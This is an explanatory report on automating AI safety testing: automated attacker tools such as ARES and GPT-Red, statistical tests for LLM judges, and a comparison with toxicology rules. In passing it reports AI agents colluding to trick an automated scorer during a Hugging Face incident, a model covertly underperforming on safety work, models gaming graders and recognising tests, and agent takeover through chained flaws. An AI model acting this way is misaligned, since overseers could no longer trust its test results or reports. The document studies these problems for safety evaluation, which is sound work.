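Biosecurity testing is harder to automate because a tester has to know whether dangerous advice would work. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes ARES, a tool that the AI company Faculty developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to support experts in this testing.

An expert gives ARES a topic. The system writes a batch of opening questions, poses as a malicious user in conversations with the target model, and scores each conversation on criteria such as accuracy, detail and the target's willingness to help. It then uses the questions that led to the riskiest conversations to write the next batch. The expert can read the highest-scoring conversations first and take over any of them from any point.

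Faculty tested ARES with seven SecureBio experts and two open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. Each expert used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another, and Faculty varied the order. The experts generated hundreds of conversations with ARES, compared with a median of five per session by hand, though some of the manual conversations ran to 50 messages. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, most consistently for the models' willingness to help, but not all differences were statistically significant.

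ARES could score higher without producing better questions, because the worst of 300 conversations will usually be more alarming than the worst of five. Running more conversations is still an advantage in a safety test, because a determined attacker can also try hundreds of times. Clarke cautions that the test set-up might also have raised the scores.

The experts still found manual conversation better for creative work and for questions that depended on subtle details of biology, and they had mixed trust in the automated scores. Clarke concludes that ARES moves the bottleneck from producing conversations to analysing them. This would let a laboratory use its experts' time better, but it would still need them. Faculty offers ARES to clients, so it has an interest in the tool's success. It hasn't yet established whether the approach works on models with strong safeguards.

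### What developers still leave to people

OpenAI plans to use GPT-Red alongside human and third-party testing. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. They also report that it has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks that seek harmful content. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that human testers will continue to cover image and multi-turn attacks. Jailbreaks are the closest of the three to the harmful outputs that most safety judges grade, so GPT-Red's best-known result provides the least evidence about the kind of test that a regulator would most want to automate.

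The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that human testers still catch things GPT-Red misses, but gives no count. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the paper on Dreadnode's agent, told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends heavily on context, and new combinations of exploits. These are informed opinions, since nobody had formally compared the agent with expert operators. More training may close some of the gaps, and OpenAI plans to train GPT-Red's successors on the types of attack it has covered least.

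OpenAI's engineers had dismissed several flaws in an agent as useless to an attacker because of other safeguards. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known method of hijacking agents and could take over another user's agent half the time, according to CyberScoop. An automated attacker might have found this takeover if given it as a goal, but the engineers probably wouldn't have listed it because they had already dismissed the flaws.

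Specialists have also found serious failures before a release. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety tested ChatGPT Agent, and that 16 of their attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI has arranged for Britain's AI Security Institute to test its biological safeguards continuously, independently of any particular launch. Neither exercise shows that automated testing would have missed the same problems.

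Automated red-teaming in such areas is also harder because a well-aligned model may refuse to write the attacks. Dheekonda has seen models refuse legitimate tests, which is why Dreadnode used a Kimi model to attack Llama Scout. OpenAI has internal models that don't refuse, but an outside evaluator would need the company's permission to use them.

It is hard to tell how inventive automated attackers are. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning. But human competitors had used this technique in nearly 14,000 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's discovery independent and acknowledge that other researchers made it at about the same time. If the discovery was independent, it is good evidence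 that an automated attacker can find the attacks that human testers find, but weaker evidence that it can find attacks they miss.

More training won't settle what counts as a failure. CSET gives the example of a tool that tricks an AI office assistant into emailing confidential information to an outsider. Its results wouldn't fully represent the risk that the assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own while working for an ordinary user. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) asks who gets to define problematic behaviour, and argues for involving the public in more than prompting a finished system. GPT-Red's 84% in OpenAI's comparison depended on people who had already written the scenarios and chosen the harmful actions.

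Companies are still paying people to look for prompt injections, the type of failure where GPT-Red has shown the clearest advantage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026, with OpenAI among the partners. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in realistic conditions.

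## How can it be shown that an automated judge may replace human graders?

The usual way is to have several people and the judge label the same outputs, then check whether the judge agrees with the group about as well as its members agree with one another. Two published tests give a yes-or-no answer to this question, often with only about 100 outputs. A judge that passes is a fair substitute for a typical grader on outputs like those in the sample. But a regulator can't tell from a pass how many harmful outputs the judge would miss, or how much a safety test with no recorded failures proves.

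### Leaving out one grader at a time

Researchers often report a judge's accuracy or kappa against the majority label. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that nobody has established what figure is good enough. Their test asks whether a team would do better to use the model or to recruit another person. At least three people label the same random sample of outputs, and the researchers then take these steps:

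1. Leave out one grader.
2. For each output, count how many of the remaining graders chose the same label as the model, and how many chose the same label as the absent grader.
3. Calculate how often the model did at least as well as the absent grader, and how often the grader did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a cost allowance from the grader's figure. The model wins if its own figure is still higher, by more than chance would explain.
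5. Repeat this for every other grader, correcting for the number of comparisons.
6. Accept the model as a replacement if it wins against at least half of the graders.

The cost allowance lets a model do somewhat worse than the human graders and still pass, because its labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for expert graders, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

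Suppose three graders at the shopping site label 100 difficult outputs. When one grader is left out, the model is closer to the other two on 6 outputs, the omitted grader is closer on 12, and they tie on 82. The model therefore does at least as well as the grader on 88% of outputs, and the grader does at least as well as the model on 94%. If the graders are experts, the allowance is 0.2, so the model has to be clearly above 74%, and it wins the comparison. If they are crowdworkers, the allowance is 0.1, so the model has to be clearly above 84%, and 88% of only 100 outputs isn't enough.

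The allowance is largest when the graders are experts, because their time costs the most. A regulator might want the opposite, since experts tend to grade the outputs where a mistake would do the most damage. Calderon and colleagues accept that the consequences of mistakes can affect the choice of allowance, and suggest that high-stakes fields could require a model to beat more than half of the graders.

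They tried the test with six models on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with at least one form of instructions. No model passed on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons on which Norman and colleagues also tested judges.

The basic test has a serious weakness when harm is rare. Suppose 2 of 100 outputs are fake reviews and the three graders agree on everything. A program that approves every output would tie with each grader on 98 outputs and lose on 2, so it would pass the test easily, even with the smallest allowance. Something similar happened with real data, where experts rating the factual consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. The only model to pass was a small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores. Across all aspects of the summaries, its scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the experts' scores.

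Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives rare labels more weight, so that harmful and harmless outputs count equally overall. The program that passes everything would then fail, but the result would depend almost entirely on the two fake reviews. By the paper's formula, the 100 outputs would carry only as much information as about 8 equally weighted ones. A developer would need a validation sample with many more harmful outputs than ordinary testing produces.

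### Putting the model on the panel

Calderon's test requires the same people to label every output, which is often impractical. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer test that needs at least three human labels per output, but different people can supply them.

The procedure draws three human labels for each output and measures how well they agree. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures agreement again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the outputs. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, the mixed panel's agreement is no more than a set margin below the all-human panel's. The margin is 10% of the human disagreement. For example, if the human panel's agreement, corrected for chance, is 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above 0.56.

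In simulations with four possible labels and known right answers, the test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the human graders when it used 100 items. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of them and fewer than 5% of the less accurate models. With only two labels, it accepted 82% of the better models even with 200 items, so a judge that answers "harmful" or "acceptable" will usually need a larger sample.

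Omar and colleagues also checked the test on an image-recognition dataset with known answers. The test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test works, though what a picture shows is much less open to dispute than what counts as harm.

Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default instructions, and in 95 when each model used the best of up to five prompting techniques. Trying several techniques also gives an inadequate judge several chances to pass, so a regulator would want to see every attempt. A drug company could similarly run one prediction program after another until it got a negative result.

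The DICES-350 dataset contains chatbot conversations that 123 people judged for safety. Four models passed the test on this dataset, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, also passed within all 13 groups of graders defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx graders.

The threshold for passing on DICES-350 was also fairly low. Human agreement was only 0.20, so the margin was 0.08 and a mixed panel could pass with agreement just above 0.12. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.20. In their simulations, a model that assigned labels at random usually passed once human agreement fell below 0.05.

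### What a pass leaves open

Both tests use human judgment as the standard, so they can't detect a mistake that the judge shares with the graders. If nobody on the panel knows enough chemistry to recognise a working recipe, a judge that recognises it will score lower than one that misses it, because it disagrees with the panel. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, the share of better models that passed fell from about 100% to 91% when the human graders had a bias that the model didn't share.

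Rare, severe failures may not appear in the sample. If one output in 200 is harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none. Even when the sample includes one, the standard versions of both tests give a missed nerve-agent recipe no more weight than a missed fake review. Calderon and colleagues allow researchers to give some labels more weight, but someone has to decide in advance which failures matter most.

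A judge that passes on one set of outputs will not necessarily pass on another. The HarmBench classifier, which caught far more of the harm in Gao's data than in Wan's, might well pass on one and fail on the other. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing a judge separately in each field where people will use it, but acknowledge that this becomes impractical with hundreds of fields.

Specialised material can be especially difficult for automated judges to label. In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) tested whether any of four leading language models could replace one of four human annotators. The annotators had labelled 263 comments that people wrote while examining vulnerable code, noting, for example, whether a comment mentioned a possible exploit. The models received definitions, examples and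 the other annotators' labels. Their accuracy was above 75%, but only about half that after correction for chance, and the researchers concluded that none of the models could reliably replace a person.

### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

A developer can also keep an imperfect judge and correct its results. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes one way to do this. The judge labels a large set of outputs, people label a small random sample of them, and the sample shows how far the judge's average is off:

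estimated harm rate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose the shopping site's judge flags 2.6% of 100,000 outputs. People label another 1,000, chosen at random, and find 2% harmful, while the judge flags 2.4% of them. The estimated rate of harmful outputs is then 2.6% + (2% − 2.4%), or 2.2%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this method, called prediction-powered inference, with corrections for measurement error such as Rogan and Gladen's. Those corrections can fail when the judge's error rates were estimated on a different dataset. Prediction-powered inference avoids that problem if people label a sample of the outputs being tested, but they have to label a new sample for each test.

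How much human work the judge saves depends on how closely its verdicts follow the human ones. With the best version of the method and unlimited model labels, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − correlation²)

ordinary ones. The correlation between the shopping site's judge and its graders is about 0.26, so 1,000 human labels would be worth about 1,071. However many outputs the judge reads, it saves less than 7% of the human labelling.

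*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that no unbiased method can do better than this formula unless it uses information about the individual prompts. It also proved, more generally, that a judge can't reduce the human labels needed by more than half if it agrees with the correct labels no more often than the evaluated model gives correct or safe answers.

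The safer a model is, the harder it is for an automated judge to replace much of the human grading in safety testing. If a model is safe 98% of the time, the judge has to be right more than 98% of the time to have any chance of cutting the number of human labels needed by more than half. For Claude Fable 5.1's responses in Anthropic's consumer app, that threshold would be 99.53%.

An automated judge can save more human labeling when harm is common. By the same formula, the HarmBench classifier would have made each human label worth about 2.9 labels in Gao's dataset, where 45% of outputs were harmful. But in experiments on two standard tests of general ability, Dorner and colleagues saw gains above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

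Some newer methods use more information about each item, so Dorner's limit may not apply to them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for different error rates on different kinds of output. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose between chatbot answers and agreed with people only 68% of the time. Researchers then trained a classifier to predict where the model and people would agree, and used it to filter the model's labels. These methods may save more work, but they still need human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to calculate how many are needed. It concludes that replacing human graders may be appropriate when little is at stake, but that expert ratings remain the standard for safety assessment.

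### What a clean result proves

Suppose a judge has passed its validation and then finds no harmful outputs in a safety test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much this should reassure anyone. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that chance below 5%, the number of trials has to satisfy

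n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A tester who sees no harm in 299 trials can rule out a harm rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without harm, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

Kaur's figure of 299 assumes that the grader recognises every harmful output. If a judge catches only a share s of them, the tester sees harm at a rate of p × s, and the formula becomes

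n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × s)

The table applies this extension to judges from earlier studies and to the shopping site's invented one.

| Judge | Harmful outputs caught | Clean trials needed to rule out a 1% harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 100% | 299 |
| HarmBench classifier, Gao's data | 97% | 307 |
| Best of Gao's three LLM judges | 65% | 460 |
| HarmBench classifier, Wan's data | 56% | 532 |
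| Shopping site's judge | 30% | 998 |
| Worst of Gao's three LLM judges | 6% | About 5,000 |

These numbers hold only if the judge is equally likely to catch every harmful output. If it always misses one kind of harm, no number of clean trials can rule that kind out. Its sensitivity also has to be the same in the new test as in the validation data, and the tester has to know it precisely. If the 65% estimate came from only 20 harmful outputs, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 44%, which would raise the requirement from 460 trials to about 680.

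The calculation also assumes that false positives don't affect the result. At the rate in Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier would wrongly flag about 49 of 307 harmless outputs. People would have to check and dismiss every one of those flags before the developer could call the test clean.

Test results are often not independent, because testers write many prompts from one template. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If the prompts come in groups of ten variants and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the tester needs about 1.9 times as many prompts, or roughly 570 instead of 299. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial, and so has an automated attacker that learns from the target's replies.

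The test prompts must also represent the prompts the model will receive after release. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This isn't surprising for prompts meant to imitate attackers, which may resemble real attacks much better. But a clean result on one mix of prompts doesn't limit how high the harm rate could be on another unless the tester can show how the two mixes are related.

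### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

A failed attack is reassuring only if the same attack would probably have worked on an unsafe model and not on a safe one. Kaur expresses this with two rates: q₁, the chance that a red-teaming procedure produces harm from an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. After n independent attempts that all fail, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

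((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the success rates are instead 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6. If both rates are 90%, a failed campaign leaves the odds unchanged. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a procedure good evidence. GPT-Red's 84% success rate against GPT-5.1, for example, doesn't show how often it would succeed against a model that a regulator considered acceptable.

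A weak judge can make an otherwise excellent procedure almost useless. Suppose each successful campaign in the 90% and 10% example produces one harmful output, and the judge detects 6% of such outputs. The campaign would then appear to succeed against 5.4% of unsafe models and 0.6% of acceptable ones. One apparent failure would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by about 1.05 instead of nine.

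The amount of evidence a regulator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, and releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Under Kaur's rule, the test must then reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of at least 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "acceptable" means 0.5%, this takes 915 trials without any harm, judged by a perfect grader. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it takes about 92,000.

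To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they know can produce the harm. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests expose them. The measured rate may still be too high if the new model, unlike the control, recognises that it is being tested and behaves better. Measuring q₀ is even harder because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable.

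Developers rarely publish even the exact numbers of harmful cases and trials behind their safety results. In a preliminary review of nine public safety documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both. It was in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the card doesn't show what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

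## Would the toxicology rule work for AI safety tests?

The toxicology rule could work for a narrow AI safety test if failures are easy to define and the damage is easy to limit. It fits poorly where people disagree about what counts as harm, and it doesn't account for a model that behaves differently because it detects the test.

### A procedure for one kind of failure

This procedure is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it. Suppose the shopping site's assistant can look up orders, and the site's operator wants to know whether the assistant reveals one customer's personal data to another. The testers fill a copy of the customer database with invented customers, so they know what the assistant could leak and put no real customer at risk. People or attacker models then collect 10,000 replies from the assistant.

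A reply fails if it tells the user anything about another customer that the user didn't already know. Two judges grade every reply:

- The rule-based judge is an ordinary program that searches for details from the invented records and for anything formatted like an address, phone number or order number. Its domain is plain text in English. A partial match, such as a first name and a town, is indeterminate.
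- The statistical judge is a safety classifier trained on replies that privacy staff have labelled. It gives each reply a score from 0 to 1, passes those below 0.2, flags those above 0.8 and treats the rest as indeterminate. Its domain covers the languages, formats and lengths in its training data.

ICH M7 similarly pairs written rules with a method that learns from data. In this table, "no answer" means either indeterminate or out-of-domain.

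| Results from the two judges | What happens to the reply |
|---|---|
| Both pass it | It counts as safe, but people grade a random 300 of these replies |
| Both flag it | It counts as a failure unless two reviewers agree that both flags are mistaken |
| One flags it, one passes it | It counts as a failure unless a reviewer shows that the flag is mistaken |
| One flags it, one gives no answer | It counts as a failure unless a reviewer dismisses the flag and also resolves the missing answer |
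| One passes it, one gives no answer | A reviewer grades it, and it counts as a failure if the reviewer can't decide |
| Neither gives an answer | Two people grade it independently, and it counts as a failure if either has doubts |

A reviewer who overrules a judge must record which words triggered the verdict, why they do or don't reveal personal data, and which previously graded replies support the decision. The record also includes the versions of both judges and the assistant. The random sample goes beyond ICH M7, which doesn't ask companies to test impurities that both methods pass.

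### Three invented replies

A tester asks where to send a faulty kettle, and the assistant gives a street address in Leeds. The rule-based judge flags the address, but the classifier passes the reply. A reviewer finds the same address on the site's public returns page, records the match and overrules the flag.

Another tester asks in Welsh for a customer's phone number, and the assistant spells out the number in Welsh words. Both judges return an out-of-domain result, so two Welsh speakers compare the reply with the invented record and grade it as a failure. If the judges had treated unfamiliar text as clean, this leak would have passed.

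The last tester claims to be sending a gift to a named customer and asks whether she still lives at the address he has for her. The assistant replies, "Yes, nothing has changed on her account since March." Both judges pass the reply because it contains no name, address or number, even though an abusive former partner could use it to confirm where she lives.

The rules for handling disagreement don't help with the third reply, because the judges agree. If they pass 9,500 replies, this one has about a 3% chance of being in the random sample of 300. If people find no failures in that sample, they can still be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed replies are failures, though that could mean more than 90 failures.

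### Nothing quite like an Ames test

A drug company that doubts a prediction can run an Ames test. The invented records allow a similar check for literal data leaks, because anyone can see whether a reply contains a particular phone number. The reply about the gift is harder to judge, and privacy staff might disagree about it.

Many other harms have no such check. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, argue that generative AI is hard to measure partly because developers deliberately make it open-ended. In their example of misinformation, graders can check facts from a model's output alone, but researchers must study users to learn whether people would believe a false statement, and the wider system to learn how it would spread. A judge that reads only the output could replace the graders but not these studies.

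A safety judgment about one AI output also covers less than a judgment about a chemical. An impurity has one structure, so its classification applies to every batch of the drug. But a model can answer a prompt safely one day and leak information in response to the same prompt the next, as Weidinger and colleagues point out. A regulator would therefore need a way to draw a conclusion about the model from judgments about many replies, and ICH M7 has no equivalent step.

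A product can pass its tests and still be dangerous if the tests measure the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models before release, describes how an American company cleared a liquid medicine in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Under the proposal, which is based mainly on aircraft certification, a regulator would list the requirements for each AI model, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them. The proposal lists creating reliable experiments as one of five major challenges.

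Kaur draws a related lesson from clinical trials, which often measure a substitute for the outcome that matters. A substitute supports claims about that outcome only if it predicts the outcome in the population concerned. The Ames test is also a substitute, but toxicologists have compared its results with those of cancer studies in animals. Weidinger and colleagues recommend building similar evidence for AI by comparing test results with the results of monitoring after release.

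### Recognising an unfamiliar case

A (Q)SAR program can break an impurity into fragments and check whether the program's training data contain them. Amberg and colleagues describe two phosphorus compounds that a statistical program predicted to be harmless but marked as out-of-domain because of one chemical group. Reviewers cleared both compounds after finding two closely related ones that had the same group and were negative in the Ames test.

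Neither step works as well with text. A language model's training data probably contains every word in the reply about the gift, so a search for unfamiliar parts would find nothing. Comparing the reply with similarly worded ones is also unreliable, because "I can't tell you whether anything has changed on her account" shares most of its words with the leak but reveals nothing.

An LLM judge will usually give a verdict on whatever it receives. The HarmBench classifier's error rates changed greatly between Gao's data and Wan's, and researchers discovered this only because people had labelled both sets. The site can set cruder limits, such as language and length, which were enough to catch the reply in Welsh. But a second judge may not handle the cases the first cannot. In Amberg and colleagues' data, whenever the rule-based method was out-of-domain, the statistical method was too.

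### A safe choice when nobody is sure

Under ICH M7, a company that can't determine whether an impurity is a mutagen can keep it below a strict intake limit. The shopping site could similarly use software to restrict the assistant to the logged-in customer's records. The assistant then couldn't reveal anyone else's orders, however badly it responded to an attack, so the site could tolerate some uncertainty about the grading.

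Mistakes may also be discovered sooner than in toxicology. A cancer caused by an impurity may take years to appear, and nobody may ever trace it to the drug. A customer whose address has leaked may complain within days, though some victims will never find out. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports to an American database revealed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports led to a warning and adjusted dosing for males aged 12 to 17. A regulator that accepted automated grading for data leaks could require companies to report incidents in the same way.

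The most dangerous outputs have no obvious equivalent of a low dose, because one complete set of instructions for a weapon may be enough to cause serious harm. A developer can restrict the model to vetted users or withhold it, but either costs far more than an Ames test.

More testing may not settle the matter either. Kaur considers a regulator trying to tell an unsafe model from one that causes harm half as often. If the unsafe model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent trials without harm would cut the odds that the tested model is the unsafe one by less than half. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends requiring other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks.

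### When the judge and the model both change

Updates to toxicology software changed few predictions from negative to positive, and the impurity being assessed stayed the same. AI developers update both the automated judge and the model under test.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how quickly a result can go out of date. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of the model with different safeguards. An early version with the separate biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, although comparable versions of earlier models had refused. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. The updated version without those classifiers refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

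Evaluators don't always get to test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute couldn't properly verify the final configuration.

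The shopping site would therefore have to apply its procedure to the exact configuration that customers will use, and repeat it after significant updates. Automated judges are well suited to this because they can grade 10,000 new replies before a human team could schedule the work. After an update to a judge, the site could also rerun it on replies that people had already labelled to check whether its error rates had changed.

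### A chemical can't recognise a test

An AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, or learn what earns a good grade, whereas an impurity reacts with bacterial DNA in the same way whether or not a regulator cares about the result.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarised the finding that agents had worked together to trick an automated scorer into accepting cheats. The problem can also appear in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

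A model's ability to recognise tests limits how much a clean result can prove. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising a whole series of tests, and behaves perfectly throughout if it does. Even with unlimited trials and a perfect judge, at least half of such models would get a clean result. If safe models always get one, a clean result can at most halve the odds that a model is unsafe. Kaur makes the general point that when a model's behaviour in every test depends on one strategy, adding tests can't reveal more than that strategy allows.

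Human testing has this weakness too, because a model can recognise when people are testing it. Automated grading adds a further risk because a developer can run the same judge millions of times during training, which gives the model many chances to learn that judge's blind spots. People's grades can also teach a model to please the grader, but no developer can collect them on that scale.

The shopping site could reduce the risk by grading with judges that the developer had never used in training, and by copying the style of real customer conversations. The first precaution conflicts with a useful feature of drug regulation, where the FDA and companies can run the same software. If an AI regulator published its judge, its decisions would be easier to check, but developers could train against the judge. The regulator might have to publish the criteria and error rates but keep the judge secret.

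### Could a model be the expert reviewer?

Much of the human work in ICH M7 is expert review, so a developer might want a model to do that too. There is little direct evidence on whether a model could reliably overrule safety judges, but a test of research judgment offers some indirect evidence.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The benchmark has 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The margin of error for each model was about 10 percentage points. Most models did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 scored only 48% at low reasoning effort.

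These results concern research proposals rather than harmful outputs, and a reviewer checking whether an address is public has a much more definite question to answer. But some of the models' mistakes would matter in any review. Reversing the order of the proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions and, by implication, on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Under the written criteria, graders were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, yet Baig and colleagues found that models still gave this too much weight. A safety reviewer that misapplied its instructions in this way could overrule correct flags.

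The human judgments used as the standard were also shaky. Ten researchers graded the proposals, and before discussion their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when the team kept only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing them. The final benchmark was even narrower, with only pairs that the original grader had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that about ten minutes per proposal was too little for a considered opinion, and that the models had also done little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

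Models do better on some related work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well they design a series of experiments and draw conclusions from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert on each task to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. But the model saw the result of each experiment before planning the next. An expert who overrules a toxicology prediction usually gets no feedback, because the company then has no reason to run the Ames test.

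None of the six models that Hong tested on broader professional tasks met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. A reviewer must also be trustworthy, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses evidence that one leading model covertly did worse on safety work. For now, the shopping site could let a model collect similar cases and draft the justification, but a person should decide whether to overrule.

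### What human testing costs

Having people decide every grade has serious disadvantages. The schedule Baig and colleagues describe takes about 90 hours of researchers' time for a benchmark of 92 pairs. Few regulators could demand that much work for every update of every model, and the grades could still be as inconsistent as those in Ganguli's study.

Automated testing also costs money. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a large set of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. But once an automated judge exists, grading another thousand outputs with it usually costs far less than paying people to read them.

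Grading can also harm the people who do it. In tests for violence or sexual abuse, they may have to read or view disturbing material for hours. Automated judges can reduce the total amount of this material that people see, but if a procedure sends them mainly flagged and disputed outputs, a larger share of what they grade will be disturbing. A company that adopted such a procedure would still need to limit graders' shifts and provide support.

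Automation's advantage is clearest when failures are rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 leaks personal data, and the shopping site's staff have time to read 1,000 replies. If they choose the replies at random and make no mistakes, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one leak. Now suppose an automated judge first screens 100,000 replies, catches 60% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. The staff would read about 1,000 flagged replies and could expect to find six of the ten leaks.

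No one would read the other four leaks. If they were all like the reply about the gift, screening another 100,000 replies would find more phone numbers and addresses, but no more leaks of that kind.
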